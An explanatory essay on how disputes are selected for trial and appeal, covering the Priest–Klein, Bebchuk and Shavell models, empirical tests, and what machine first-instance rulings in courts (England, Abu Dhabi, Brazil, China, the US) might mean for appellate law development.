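# Appeal rates and the selection of disputes that reach human appellate courts

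## How a dispute reaches an appellate court, and why machine rulings raise the question

An appellate court reviews decisions made by a trial court, a tribunal or a government agency. The body that rules first on a dispute is called the first instance, and a party who loses there can usually ask a higher court to change the result. The appeal rate is the number of appeals filed divided by the number of decisions that the parties could have appealed, and it is generally low. The appealed cases are not a random sample of those decisions, because settlement, cost and the parties' expectations all influence which cases continue. Legal scholars and economists call this a selection effect.

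Which disputes are appealed matters to people outside the case because appellate courts in many countries make law as well as apply it, but only through the cases that reach them. Courts have begun to use artificial intelligence to research, summarise and draft, and some may eventually let machines give the first ruling in ordinary disputes. If human judges then heard only challenges to those rulings, their influence on the law would depend on which litigants chose to bring one.

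### From a disputed debt to a binding ruling

Suppose that a finance company claims $3,000 from a woman on an old store card. She stopped paying seven years ago, and her state gives a lender six years to sue. The company replies that one automatic transfer of $20, which she had forgotten to cancel, went through four years ago, and that a part payment starts the six years afresh. No court in the state has ever ruled on whether a forgotten transfer counts. Hers is therefore a novel dispute, meaning that its outcome turns on a legal question that existing authority does not settle. (A case is also novel if it turns on a settled rule that there is good reason to change.)

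The dispute begins with letters and phone calls. If she pays, or the company writes the debt off, it ends there and leaves no public record. Otherwise the company files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and she must answer by a deadline. If she misses it, the court can enter a default judgment, which gives the company what it asked for without anyone examining the transfer. She may well have no lawyer to warn her of this. More than three quarters of claims in American state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to a figure cited in *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI.

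If she answers, the two sides may settle, say for $1,500, which ends the case without resolving the legal question. If they don't settle, the judge may dismiss the claim, give summary judgment (a ruling without a trial, available when the important facts are not in dispute), or hold a trial. The judgment binds the woman and the company, but not another judge in the same court who hears a similar case.

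The loser can appeal. Appellate judges normally read the record and the written arguments rather than hearing the witnesses again, and they decide whether the first judge made a mistake that affected the result. In most American states the first appeal is an appeal as of right, which means it goes to an intermediate court that must hear it. A further appeal goes to a court of last resort, usually the state supreme court, whose judges choose which cases to take. Lawyers call this discretionary review. Suppose the intermediate court holds that a forgotten transfer does not restart the six years, and publishes an opinion explaining why. That opinion is a precedent, a ruling that lower courts in the state must follow. Appellate courts also mark many of their rulings as not binding. If the judges had done that here, the woman would still have won, but the next borrower would have had to argue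 the same question again.

An appellate court does two kinds of work in such an appeal. If the trial judge had miscounted the years, fixing the ruling for the two parties would be error correction. Deciding what a forgotten transfer means for every future debt is law development. A single opinion often does both, but the demand for each has a different source. A losing party wants the error corrected and usually has no particular interest in the rule.

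Few disputes reach an appellate court. Farole and Cohen (2011), in *Appeals of Civil Trials Concluded in 2005*, followed a national sample of American state court trials through the appellate courts for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. State courts received about 7.5 million civil claims in a year. In the places that kept count, trials made up about 3% of the injury, contract and property cases that courts disposed of. Nationally, there were an estimated 26,950 such trials in 2005, and the parties appealed 3,970 of them. They withdrew 760 appeals, often because they had settled, and the appellate courts dismissed another 790 for procedural faults, lack of jurisdiction or other reasons. Judges decided the remaining 2,420 on the merits and reversed or modified the result in 840.

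That is roughly one appellate decision on the merits for every 3,100 claims filed. The ratio is rough because the 7.5 million claims include every kind of civil case, while the trials cover only three. Farole and Cohen also left out appeals from dismissals, summary judgments and default judgments, so the true number of appellate decisions was higher. The exact losses at each stage are uncertain, but by far the largest comes before trial, when no appellate judge has any say. A claim over a $3,000 debt would be unlikely to get past that stage. Appeals decided on the merits also took an average of 14 months from filing, which is a long time to pursue a dispute over a store card.

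### Why courts wait for parties

A court generally cannot go looking for problems that nobody has raised, such as a forgotten transfer. Someone with a stake in the outcome has to bring the case, and someone has to challenge the ruling for it to reach an appellate court. The judges then mostly consider only the points the parties have argued. Even a supreme court with full control over which cases it hears can choose only from the petitions it receives.

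There are decent reasons for this passivity. A judge who chose the dispute would find it hard to look neutral in deciding it. The parties know the facts, and each has a motive to find the arguments the other would rather not raise, so the judges get a better-tested question than they could frame alone. A ruling in a real dispute also has consequences that everyone in the room can see, which tends to make judges more careful about sweeping statements of principle.

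The drawback is that the supply of legal questions depends on private decisions made for private reasons. The woman with the store card stands to save $3,000. A ruling in her favour might save thousands of other borrowers far more, but she would collect none of that, and a lawyer's fee for the appeal could easily exceed her whole debt. The finance company, by contrast, is a repeat player, a party that expects many similar cases and so cares about the rule as well as the result. If it fears losing on the forgotten transfer, it can forgive her debt the week before the hearing and raise the point later against someone with a weaker case. She would have little reason to refuse. The court cannot insist on deciding the question, though some legal systems let a higher body or an official start a review without either party.

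With a human-only appellate tier, machines could give first rulings quickly and at little cost, while only human judges could decide appeals and change the law. The attraction is that machines would apply settled rules and people would keep the power to say what the rules should be. But the design depends on disputes that raise new questions continuing to reach the judges. The woman would have to submit her dispute, see from the machine's ruling that the point about the transfer was open, and think it worth challenging a result she could accept with one click. Enough people like her would have to do so, in enough different kinds of dispute, for the judges to notice where the law is unsettled. If they did not, the machine's reading of the part-payment rule would govern every such debt in practice, though no human judge had ever considered it.

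### What machines decide today

Courts use AI mostly to assist judges, and only rarely to rule without them. A system that summarises a file, or even drafts a complete judgment, is still assisting if the decision has no force until a judge adopts it and the judge is free to reject it.

In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, commits judges to adopting AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides the senior judges and officials who run pilots and oversee the tools. Separate guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), covers individual judges, their clerks and support staff. HMCTS (2026), the service that administers the courts,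 lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymising documents as uses it is exploring, none of which produces a ruling that anyone could appeal.

Abu Dhabi has gone further while keeping the same formal position. In late July 2026 its Judicial Department announced an AI Judicial Platform to cover all stages of judicial work, and described it as the first integrated system of its kind in the world. In the official text, supplied by the state news agency WAM and published by Aletihad, the department promised full human supervision and validation, with a first phase in September and a rollout over 18 months. The law firm HSF Kramer dates the launch to 28 July, but the official text describes only planning meetings at that point. The first phase went live in September. According to Aletihad's *قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026),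 it includes a "judicial assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts. The assistant analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision that does not bind the judge, and drafts the judgment, citing legislation and earlier rulings.

A draft judgment with a recommended outcome is much closer to a ruling than a transcript is, and Brazil's caseload shows why courts want such drafts. Ferrari and colleagues report about 83.8 million active proceedings there in 2023 and an average of 8.6 final rulings per judge per working day. Rio de Janeiro's state court built a tool called ASSIS that drafts decisions from the case file and existing case law, and the Supreme Court has one called MARIA that drafts summaries and headnotes. Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts below the Supreme Court, is unusually explicit about the limits on such tools. It forbids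 judges to let generative AI determine an outcome, or even to ask it what they should decide. Ferrari, herself a federal judge, sat on the group that drafted the resolution, so the account is well informed but not detached. The rule settles who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that a judge with less than an hour for each final ruling will read the draft sceptically.

More than 50 courts in the United States are testing AI for research, document review and case management. Under guidance from several states, only judges can decide cases, and New York's October 2025 policy bars judges from using AI to make decisions they are ethically bound to make themselves. Appellate judges have also experimented with AI. Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, asked ChatGPT and other language models whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping", and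 concluded that such models can help judges find the ordinary meaning of words. A human-only appellate tier therefore has to mean one in which people make the decisions and answer for them, even if they consult a machine.

The line between assisting a judge and ruling is hardest to draw in China. The Supreme People's Court introduced a national legal model, FaXin, in 2024. Ferrari and colleagues, relying on a forthcoming study, report that the system sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and that the record feeds into the judge's performance review. Judges may still reject the recommendation, but doing so puts their own review at risk, and over many cases the formal freedom could come to mean little. A system called Xiao Zhi, used in Hangzhou since 2019, can reportedly decide some e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes itself.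 It is the closest example in the comparison to a machine ruling on a contested claim. The evidence for it is thin, since the account of China rests on public documents and secondary literature, and Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how far AI contributes to Chinese decisions overall, or whether a litigant can object to its use.

The best-documented systems that act without human involvement handle simpler tasks. In June 2026, before the new platform existed, Yousef Saeed Al Abri, undersecretary of Abu Dhabi's Judicial Department, listed services that the department already runs without human intervention (Emirates 24|7, *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services*, 2026). Once a person pays a fine, the system issues the orders that lift a travel ban or cancel an arrest warrant. It also opens enforcement files in tenancy cases and pays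 out money to people enforcing a claim. These orders have legal force, but most follow from a fact that a computer can check, such as a payment, and leave little to argue about, unlike the question of the forgotten transfer.

Machine rulings in contested first-instance cases are still largely in the future, but assistive AI tools already affect appeals. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court's order that relied on nonexistent cases. Ferrari and colleagues cite this as an example of AI-invented citations passing from a lawyer's filing into a court's decision. The appellate judges could address the order because a party appealed.

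Brazil's higher courts use AI to sort appeals. The Supreme Court's VICTOR system, introduced in 2019, flagged incoming appeals that seemed to raise one of 28 constitutional themes already established as important enough for the court to hear, and a civil servant checked the result. Because it learned from known themes, it had no evident means of spotting new ones. At the Superior Court of Justice, which has the last word on non-constitutional law, a system called Athos groups appeals that raise similar points so that one binding precedent can decide them all. Ferrari and colleagues credit it with contributing to a fall in caseload. By mid-2021, more than 350,000 cases had ended in the lower courts through settlement, withdrawal or a decision not to appeal. The federal government's lawyers filed 11.2% fewer appeals of this type than in the same period a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison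 made during a pandemic cannot show how much of this Athos caused. An effect is plausible, however, because a party who can see that a precedent already covers the point has less reason to appeal.

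## The Priest–Klein model of which disputes are litigated

A party who can predict the outcome of a case has little reason to pay for a ruling. American scholars of law and economics built that idea into models of litigation in the early 1970s, and Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used it to work out which disputes go to trial. They argued that trials are not a random sample of disputes, because parties tend to settle when they can agree on the likely outcome. They also predicted that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the remaining cases. The model does not cover the later decision to appeal, but any appeal from a trial comes from this smaller group of cases.

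### When the parties cannot settle

Suppose that a driver hits a cyclist, and both sides expect a court to award $90,000 if it finds the driver liable. They disagree only about how likely that is. The cyclist will settle for any sum that beats what she expects from a trial after costs, and the driver will pay anything up to what he expects a trial to cost him. If her minimum is higher than his maximum, they have no deal to make. Priest and Klein took this test from earlier work by William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould. In symbols, the parties go to trial if

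Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Here Pp and Pd are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the probability that the plaintiff will win. J is the judgment the plaintiff would receive, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, and S is their combined cost of settling. The left side measures how much more optimistic the plaintiff is about her case than the defendant is. The right side is the saving from settlement as a share of the amount in dispute.

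Suppose a trial costs each side $20,000 and a settlement costs each side $5,000. Settling then saves them a combined $30,000, a third of the $90,000 at stake. If the cyclist thinks she has a 70% chance of winning and the driver thinks she has a 50% chance, she will accept anything above $48,000 and he will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If their estimates are instead 80% and 40%, she wants at least $57,000 and he will pay no more than $51,000, so they go to trial.

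Small claims are less likely to meet this condition. Pp − Pd cannot exceed 1, so if settling saves more than the sum in dispute, no disagreement is large enough to cause a trial. If fighting over the $3,000 store-card debt would together cost the woman and the finance company $3,500 more than settling, they would settle however sure each was of its own reading of the law, unless one of them cared about something beyond the debt.

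The condition also assumes that the parties always settle when a settlement acceptable to both exists. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of the model and its tests, Klerman and Lee (2025) point out that this is much less obvious than the claim that a trial must follow when no such settlement exists. The parties can bargain so hard that they lose a settlement both would have preferred.

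### Disputes on a line

Earlier models took the two probabilities as given, while Priest and Klein derived them from the facts of the dispute. In their model, each dispute is a point, y, on an infinite line, and the worse the defendant's conduct, the further right the point lies. The decision standard, y∗, is a fixed point on the same line. The plaintiff wins if y is at or to the right of y∗, and the defendant wins otherwise. The court's decision involves no chance, so the true probability that the plaintiff wins is always 0 or 1.

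Both parties know y∗, but neither knows y exactly. The plaintiff estimates it as yp = y + εp and the defendant as yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so a small σ means that both parties judge their case accurately. Each party uses its estimate and σ to calculate the probability that y is greater than y∗. The plaintiff's probability is Pp and the defendant's is Pd.

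Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, illustrate the idea with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. Let σ be 5 miles an hour. If the driver was doing 50 and each side errs by 5 in its own favour, the plaintiff believes the speed was 55 and the defendant believes it was 45. Their estimates are 10 miles an hour apart, but both sides regard liability as almost certain, so they settle. If the driver was doing exactly 30, the same errors produce estimates of 35 and 25. The plaintiff then puts her chance of winning at about 84% and the defendant puts it at about 16%, a gap easily large enough to lead to a trial.

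Klerman and Lee work through a smaller disagreement of one standard deviation. If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation to the left gives her 16%, a difference of 34 percentage points. If both estimates are moved two standard deviations to the left, the plaintiff gives herself 2.2% and the defendant gives her 0.1%, a difference of about 2 points. Priest and Klein set the saving from settlement at one third of the stakes in their simulations. With that saving, a disagreement of one standard deviation is just large enough to produce a trial when the estimates are near the standard, but much too small when they are far from it.

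Trials therefore cluster around the standard. As σ shrinks, the cluster narrows, and within a narrow enough band any smooth distribution of disputes is almost flat. About as many tried cases then fall on each side of the standard, so the plaintiff win rate approaches 50%. This would happen even if plaintiffs deserved to win nine disputes in ten, because the parties would settle nearly all of the easy ones.

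### Five hypotheses and their proofs

Priest and Klein relied on graphs and simulations, and nobody proved their results for three decades. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) separated several claims that readers had often conflated, then supplied proofs.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Result under the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes | True |
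| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' errors approach zero, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% | True if the stakes are equal |
| Fifty-percent bias | The plaintiffs' win rate at trial is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if the parties are very accurate; otherwise it depends on the distribution of disputes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The party with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | True in the limit |
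| No inferences | Win rates at trial carry no information about the law or the judges | False under plausible assumptions |

The proof of the fifty-percent limit relies on symmetry. Disputes equally far to the left and right of the standard are equally likely to go to trial. If disputes were spread evenly along the whole line, plaintiffs would win half of all trials however large the parties' errors were. For other distributions, Lee and Klerman need the errors to shrink towards zero and the distribution to be continuous, bounded and positive everywhere. The distribution's shape does not otherwise affect the limit.

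The bias hypothesis is weaker because it concerns parties who still make sizeable errors. Suppose plaintiffs deserve to win 52% of all disputes, but most of the cases they deserve to win are close and most of the ones they deserve to lose are hopeless. The hopeless cases settle for very little and the close ones go to trial. Plaintiffs then win well over 52% of trials, so selection has moved the win rate away from 50%.

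Unequal stakes change the condition for trial. If the plaintiff gains αJ by winning and the defendant loses J, the parties go to trial when αPp − Pd exceeds (C − S)/J. An α below 1 means the defendant has more at stake. With α at one half and the saving from settlement at one third of J, even a plaintiff who is certain of winning goes to trial only if the defendant puts the plaintiff's chances below one in six. More worried defendants settle, and defendants win most of the cases that remain. Lee and Klerman suggest product liability as an example, since a manufacturer that loses may damage its reputation and help other claimants. A patent holder that sues has more at stake than the defendant, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would prevent it from enforcing the patent against anyone else. The finance company, as a repeat player, resembles the patent holder.

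The no-inferences hypothesis would have had the widest practical consequences. If it were true, a change in the law that favoured employees would not change their win rate, because employers would settle the newly strong claims. Priest and Klein thought selection was about that strong, mainly because only about 1% of American cases went to trial and they inferred that the other 99% settled. Later researchers found that judges dispose of many cases on motions such as summary judgment. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and report that rates elsewhere are often 20% or lower. These rates are far from the limit, where every case would settle.

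Priest and Klein had also misjudged the saving from settlement. They took their figure of one third from the usual contingent fee, the share of the winnings that an American plaintiff's lawyer keeps. But if the fee is a flat third whether or not the case settles, the plaintiff saves nothing on it by settling. The figure also leaves out the defendant's costs.

Klerman and Lee conclude that selection is only partial, and that win rates can reveal something about the law. Gelbach, in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013, revised 2016), considers them too optimistic, arguing that the conditions they rely on are so hard to check that adopting them is little different from assuming there is no selection. Lee and Klerman themselves note that a change in the law that favours plaintiffs can lower plaintiffs' win rate at trial if the parties take the overall distribution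 of disputes into account and predict very accurately.

### When one side knows more

In the original model, the two sides are equally well informed. Most later theorists assumed that one side knows more, as a surgeon may know better than the patient whether carelessness caused an operation to go wrong. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, the defendant knows the true probability of losing, while the plaintiff knows only how that probability varies across cases. The plaintiff makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement demand.

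In the example of the $90,000 claim, with $20,000 in defence costs and no cost of settling, suppose the plaintiff demands $50,000. Any defendant with more than a one-in-three chance of losing does better to pay, because a trial would cost him more than $50,000 on average. Defendants with stronger cases refuse. The cases that go to trial are therefore the ones that favour the better-informed side, not especially close ones, and they include some that the plaintiff has almost no hope of winning.

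Steven Shavell simplified this in 1996 to two types of defendant. The plaintiff sets a demand that only the defendants more likely to lose accept, so her win rate at trial is her chance of beating the others. That chance could be 5% or 90%, so the model allows any win rate. In another version, by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, the informed party makes the offer, and trial becomes steadily more likely as that party's case gets stronger. Selection occurs in all of these models, as Klerman and Lee stress, but none of them predicts a 50% win rate.

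The two families of models have different implications for whether trials will bring difficult questions to the surface. In the Priest–Klein model, the parties go to court because the outcome is hard to predict, whereas in Bebchuk's, they go because one party already knows the odds but cannot credibly convey them to the other.

The assumption that one side knows everything and the other almost nothing is extreme. Klerman and colleagues give the example of a dismissed worker who sues for discrimination. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, the employer knows more about how her work compared with other people's, and each knows something about both. When they modeled both sides as having overlapping but imperfect information and making formal offers, close cases were again more likely to go to trial in most versions of the model. The win rate depended on how the sides bargained.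 Whichever side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer settled nearly all the cases it was likely to lose and won more than half of its trials. If instead each side submitted a secret figure to a third party, and the case settled at the midpoint whenever the figures overlapped, the win rate could be 50% if the two sides had equal costs and bargained equally hard.

A win rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the tried cases were close. One side can win most trials even if nearly all of them were close, as long as most slightly favored that side. Lopsided cases can also produce a 50 percent win rate. Klerman and colleagues describe a model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman in which, when litigation is cheap, the lopsided cases are the ones that go to trial, and plaintiffs' sure wins are as common as their sure losses.

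### Tests on court records

The direct way to test for selection is to compare tried cases with settled ones, but a settlement usually leaves no record of who would have won. David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2007) therefore asked experts to read the files of medical malpractice claims and decide whether a medical error had occurred. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test available, and the evidence of selection is strong. It supports the idea that close cases go to trial less clearly, since the parties were more likely to settle strong claims than weak ones. Doctors have reputations to protect, which fits the asymmetric-stakes hypothesis, but they also know more about what happened, which fits Bebchuk's model equally well.

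Daniel Klerman (2012) found a natural experiment in thirteenth-century England, where victims and their families could prosecute crimes privately. Early in the century the parties could settle such cases. Later the judges stopped honouring settlements and took jury verdicts anyway, which at first probably surprised people who had already settled. Those verdicts show how settled cases would have ended at trial. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in one group, either the settled or the litigated cases, and 37% in the other, a gap far too large to be chance. Klerman and Lee say the higher figure is for the litigated cases, but later in the same essay they list this study among those with low plaintiff win rates at trial, so one of the two statements must be a mistake. Either way, the settled cases were very different from the litigated ones.

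*Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) found almost no difference between settled and tried cases. It used the closing statements of contingent-fee cases in New York City, which record both settlements and awards. When the researchers multiplied the trial awards by the plaintiffs' overall chance of winning, the results matched the settlements almost exactly in both average and spread. Existing models all implied some selection, so they had to build a new one to fit the data. Because they compared amounts of money, they might not have detected selection by legal difficulty if difficult cases were worth about as much as easy ones.

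Selection may also begin before settlement, with the decision to sue. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), a study of more than 200,000 federal lawsuits, proposes that individuals vary more than companies in how readily they litigate. In this theory, a person who finds suing easy or satisfying will bring weaker claims and hold out longer. As expected, cases brought by individuals went to trial more often, and those plaintiffs won less often.

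Most tests of the model have focused on its prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials. Nearly all researchers who check only the win rate find a different figure, but this proves little if the stakes are unequal or if settlement is too rare for the 50% limit to apply. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, devised a better test by comparing types of case and individual judges in the American federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about 10% of cases were tried, but win rates varied widely where trials were common. In later work he found that win rates also moved towards 50% between the early and late stages of litigation. This counts against models in which only one side is well informed, since they imply that the better-informed side should win a growing share of the remaining cases as others settle.

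Evidence on the remaining hypotheses is sparser. Daniel Kessler and colleagues (1996) compared many kinds of case and found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often where the defendant had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue (1995) tested the no-inferences hypothesis on employment discrimination claims. They expected recessions to bring weaker claims, because dismissed workers who cannot find another job are more likely to sue. If selection hid every change in the quality of cases, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial should have stayed the same, but it fell in recessions.

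*Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) tests the model in Taiwan, where conditions are far from those it was designed for. Of the 476,709 civil cases in the study, only 24% settled. Taiwanese courts also have no American-style discovery, which lets each side demand the other's documents, so unequal information should last longer. Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure and subject, and compared each group's settlement rate with its plaintiffs' win rate. Groups with a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher had, on average, a win rate about 2 points closer to 50%, or about 1 point closer excluding debt collection. The study found no such relationship among cases worth more than $75,000.

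Chang and Hubbard at first regarded their results as strongly suggestive evidence for the model. The published version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (2021), reports "at best weak support" for the fifty-percent hypothesis. The later assessment is safer, because the effect was small and disappeared in the larger cases. The evidence was stronger for the trial condition, which implies that settlement becomes less common as the stakes rise relative to the cost of litigating. The Taiwanese data showed this pattern within each of the three court procedures.

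They had set debt collection apart because they doubted that theories of settlement applied to it. Debt collection made up more than half of the cases in their main comparison, and there is usually little doubt about whether the borrower owes the money. Official figures showed that about 70% of money-lending cases ended in default judgments, compared with about 17% of other cases. The woman with the store card is in this category. The model describes two people who each estimate their chances and then bargain, so it does not fit a borrower who never answers the complaint.

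A more general objection is that the model may be too flexible to fail a test. Gelbach proved that if stakes and costs can vary from case to case, a generalised version of the model can reproduce the results of any other litigation model. It can also produce any win rate, even when both sides' beliefs are equally and almost perfectly accurate. Court records seldom show what each party stood to lose, so a researcher can often explain away a result that doesn't fit the model. There is much stronger evidence that settlement changes the mix of cases than that the remaining cases are close.

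### Close facts and unsettled law

Even a trial list made up entirely of close cases might contain few that raise new legal questions. In the Priest–Klein model, the parties know the decision standard and are unsure only where their own case falls in relation to it. This assumption fits a dispute about how fast a car was going. The woman and the finance company, however, agree on the date and amount of the forgotten transfer. They are unsure what the standard is, because no court in the state has set one.

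The model can accommodate some of this. Lee and Klerman allow a party's error to come from misreading the law as well as the facts, and a disagreement about the law can widen the gap between Pp and Pd just as a disagreement about speed can. But a party can misread the law only if a correct reading already exists for the court to apply, and in a novel dispute the court has to supply one. Until it does, the same doubt affects every case with a similar payment, and a single precedent can remove it. Only the company has a stake in that precedent beyond the one debt, so there is no reason to expect a win rate near 50%.

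Trial statistics cannot easily separate the two kinds of doubt either. Waldfogel estimated that outcomes were harder to predict in injury cases than in contract or property cases, and took this as support for critics who say the legal standards for injuries are poorly understood. But σ covers everything that makes a result hard to foresee, including disputed memories of what happened, which are more common in injury cases.

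The model is about whole cases, but appellate courts rule on particular legal issues. Rantanen points out in *Why Priest-Klein Cannot Apply to Individual Issues in Patent Cases* that a patent suit usually raises several issues, and that a patent holder with an even chance overall need not have an even chance on each. A case can be a toss-up because of one unreliable witness while every legal point in it is routine. The driver who was doing somewhere near 30 may well go to trial because the facts are uncertain, and the judgment will leave an appellate court nothing new to decide about speed limits.

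## The decision to appeal and its effect on the law

In the basic economic model, a party who loses at first instance appeals if the chance of reversal, multiplied by what the party would gain from it, exceeds the cost of the appeal. Two parties with the same chance and the same cost can still choose differently, because a reversal may be worth far more to one of them. Losing parties' choices determine which legal questions appellate judges can answer.

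### What a reversal is worth

Suppose a landlord keeps a departing tenant's $2,000 deposit under a clause that charges her for repainting. No appellate court in the state has ruled on whether such clauses are valid. The tenant sues and loses. Her lawyer puts her chance of winning an appeal at 30% and the cost at $3,000. The appeal is worth 30% of $2,000, or $600, so she should drop it. She should drop it even if she were certain to win, unless she could recover her costs.

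Now suppose she had won, and the landlord is a company with 1,000 leases containing the same clause. If it expects judges to strike the clause down every time, a reversal would save it $2,000 on each lease, or $2 million. A 30% chance of that is worth $600,000, so the company would pay $3,000 to appeal.

The answer changes if the company already wins some of these disputes, because a precedent against the clause would end those wins. Let p be the company's chance of winning the appeal, q the share of deposits it would keep if no appellate court ever ruled, and V the total at stake. A ruling replaces q with either 1 or 0, so before legal costs it is worth (p − q)V on average. With p at 30% and q at zero, that is the $600,000 above. If judges are evenly split, q is 50% and the ruling is worth minus $400,000, so the company does better to refund one deposit and avoid a ruling. In practice q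 may be close to 1, because many tenants never sue, and the company then has almost nothing to gain from a precedent.

The company may gain from preventing an appeal even after it wins. Suppose that the tenant lost, that hardly anyone else contests the clause, and that a legal charity offers to run her appeal for free. With a 30% chance of reversal, the company's expected loss is about $600,000, while the tenant can recover $2,000 at most. If the company offers her $3,000 to withdraw, she does better than she could by winning. The charity may want the precedent, but the claim is hers to settle. A tenants' union with as much at stake as the company would be much harder to buy off.

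Landes and Posner (1978), in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, added a party's interest in later disputes to the standard model of litigation. They called this interest the party's "future stakes" and expected appeals to become more common as both immediate and future stakes rise.

The price of a first ruling affects which disputes reach one, but it does not affect the loser's decision to appeal, because the loser has already paid it. If a machine would rule on a deposit dispute for $20, tenants with $200 claims would use it, and almost none of them would have reason to spend $3,000 on an appeal. The appeal rate would fall even if the losers in large cases appealed as often as before.

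### Appeals as error correction

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explained why legal systems let the loser decide whether to appeal instead of having a higher court choose which rulings to check. The loser often knows more than the court about whether something went wrong. If losers appeal mainly when there was a mistake, the higher court can correct mistakes without reviewing the other rulings.

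This works only if the cost of an appeal falls in the right range. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process"* (1996) gives the condition as Rc > c > Rn. Rc is the expected return from appealing a mistaken ruling, Rn is the return from appealing a correct one, and c is the loser's cost. Suppose that appellate judges reverse 60% of mistaken rulings and, through errors of their own, 10% of correct ones. An appeal costing $3,000 then has very different effects at different stakes:

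| Amount at stake | Return if the ruling was mistaken (Rc) | Return if it was correct (Rn) | Who appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,200 | $200 | Nobody |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | Only losers with a mistaken ruling |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | Every loser |

A court can restore the condition with a fee or a subsidy. In the $100,000 cases, a $10,000 fee would deter unjustified appeals and leave justified ones worth bringing. In the $2,000 cases, a $2,000 subsidy would cut the cost of appealing to $1,000, and only tenants with a real complaint would appeal.

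Edward Schwartz objected that if only losers who were wronged by a mistake appeal, judges should infer a mistake from the appeal itself. They could then reverse every ruling that reached them, but once losers noticed, all of them would appeal. Shavell replied that judges are supposed to base their decisions on what happened at trial, and that the civil procedure teachers he asked thought it would be improper to cite the appeal itself as a reason for reversal.

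The argument applies less well to novel disputes. The tenant may know that the judge misread the date on her lease, but nobody knows how an appellate court will rule on repainting clauses. Her private information is about the judge's error, and a novel question may involve no error.

The loser's gain from an appeal can also differ from everyone else's. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) considers an appeal that costs the appellant $40,000, the opponent $30,000 and the court $30,000, with a reversal worth $250,000. The appellant will appeal if the chance of reversal is above 16%, but the full cost justifies an appeal only if the chance is above 40%. On these figures, people appeal too often. They can also appeal too rarely when a reversal would settle the law, because most of its value goes to people outside the case. Shavell notes that if such a reversal is worth $100,000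 to the appellant and $150,000 to society, a $50,000 reward for winning would in principle close the gap.

He also proposed letting losers ask the appellate court for a cheaper preliminary review, at a total cost of perhaps $20,000, and go on to a full appeal only if the judges thought the case promising. In his example, this is the best course when the initial chance of reversal is between 23% and 69%. He found no legal system that lets losers choose between such a review and a direct appeal. The option would matter more if machines gave the first rulings, because losers could then get a first human opinion for much less than the cost of a full appeal.

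The possibility of appeal can also improve rulings that nobody challenges. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator (whoever decides first) who has personal leanings but wants to avoid reversal, and parties who both know what the appellate court would do. If the correct award is $10,000 and an appeal costs each side $3,000, no one will challenge an award between $7,000 and $13,000. An adjudicator who favours landlords can therefore go as low as $7,000 without prompting an appeal. In the simplest version of the model, the threat of appeal keeps every ruling inside this band and no appeals take place. The band widens as the cost of appealing rises, and with two levels of appeal the costs of both are added together.

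For a $2,000 deposit, no ruling between zero and $5,000 would be worth appealing, and that range covers every ruling a judge could plausibly make. Cheap machine rulings would bring many more disputes into this range. A machine has no career that reversals could harm, so reversals would improve its rulings only if the people who run it responded to them. A small but consistent bias towards landlords could affect thousands of tenants without making any appeal worthwhile.

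The success rate of appeals does not simply measure how well trial courts perform. *Why do Plaintiffs Lose Appeals?* (Eisenberg and Farber, 2011) starts from the finding that plaintiffs who appeal after losing a trial succeed less often than defendants who do. Many scholars had attributed this gap to a belief among appellate judges that trial courts favour plaintiffs. The gap could also arise because losing plaintiffs appeal more readily, whatever their chances, or because they brought weaker cases to trial.

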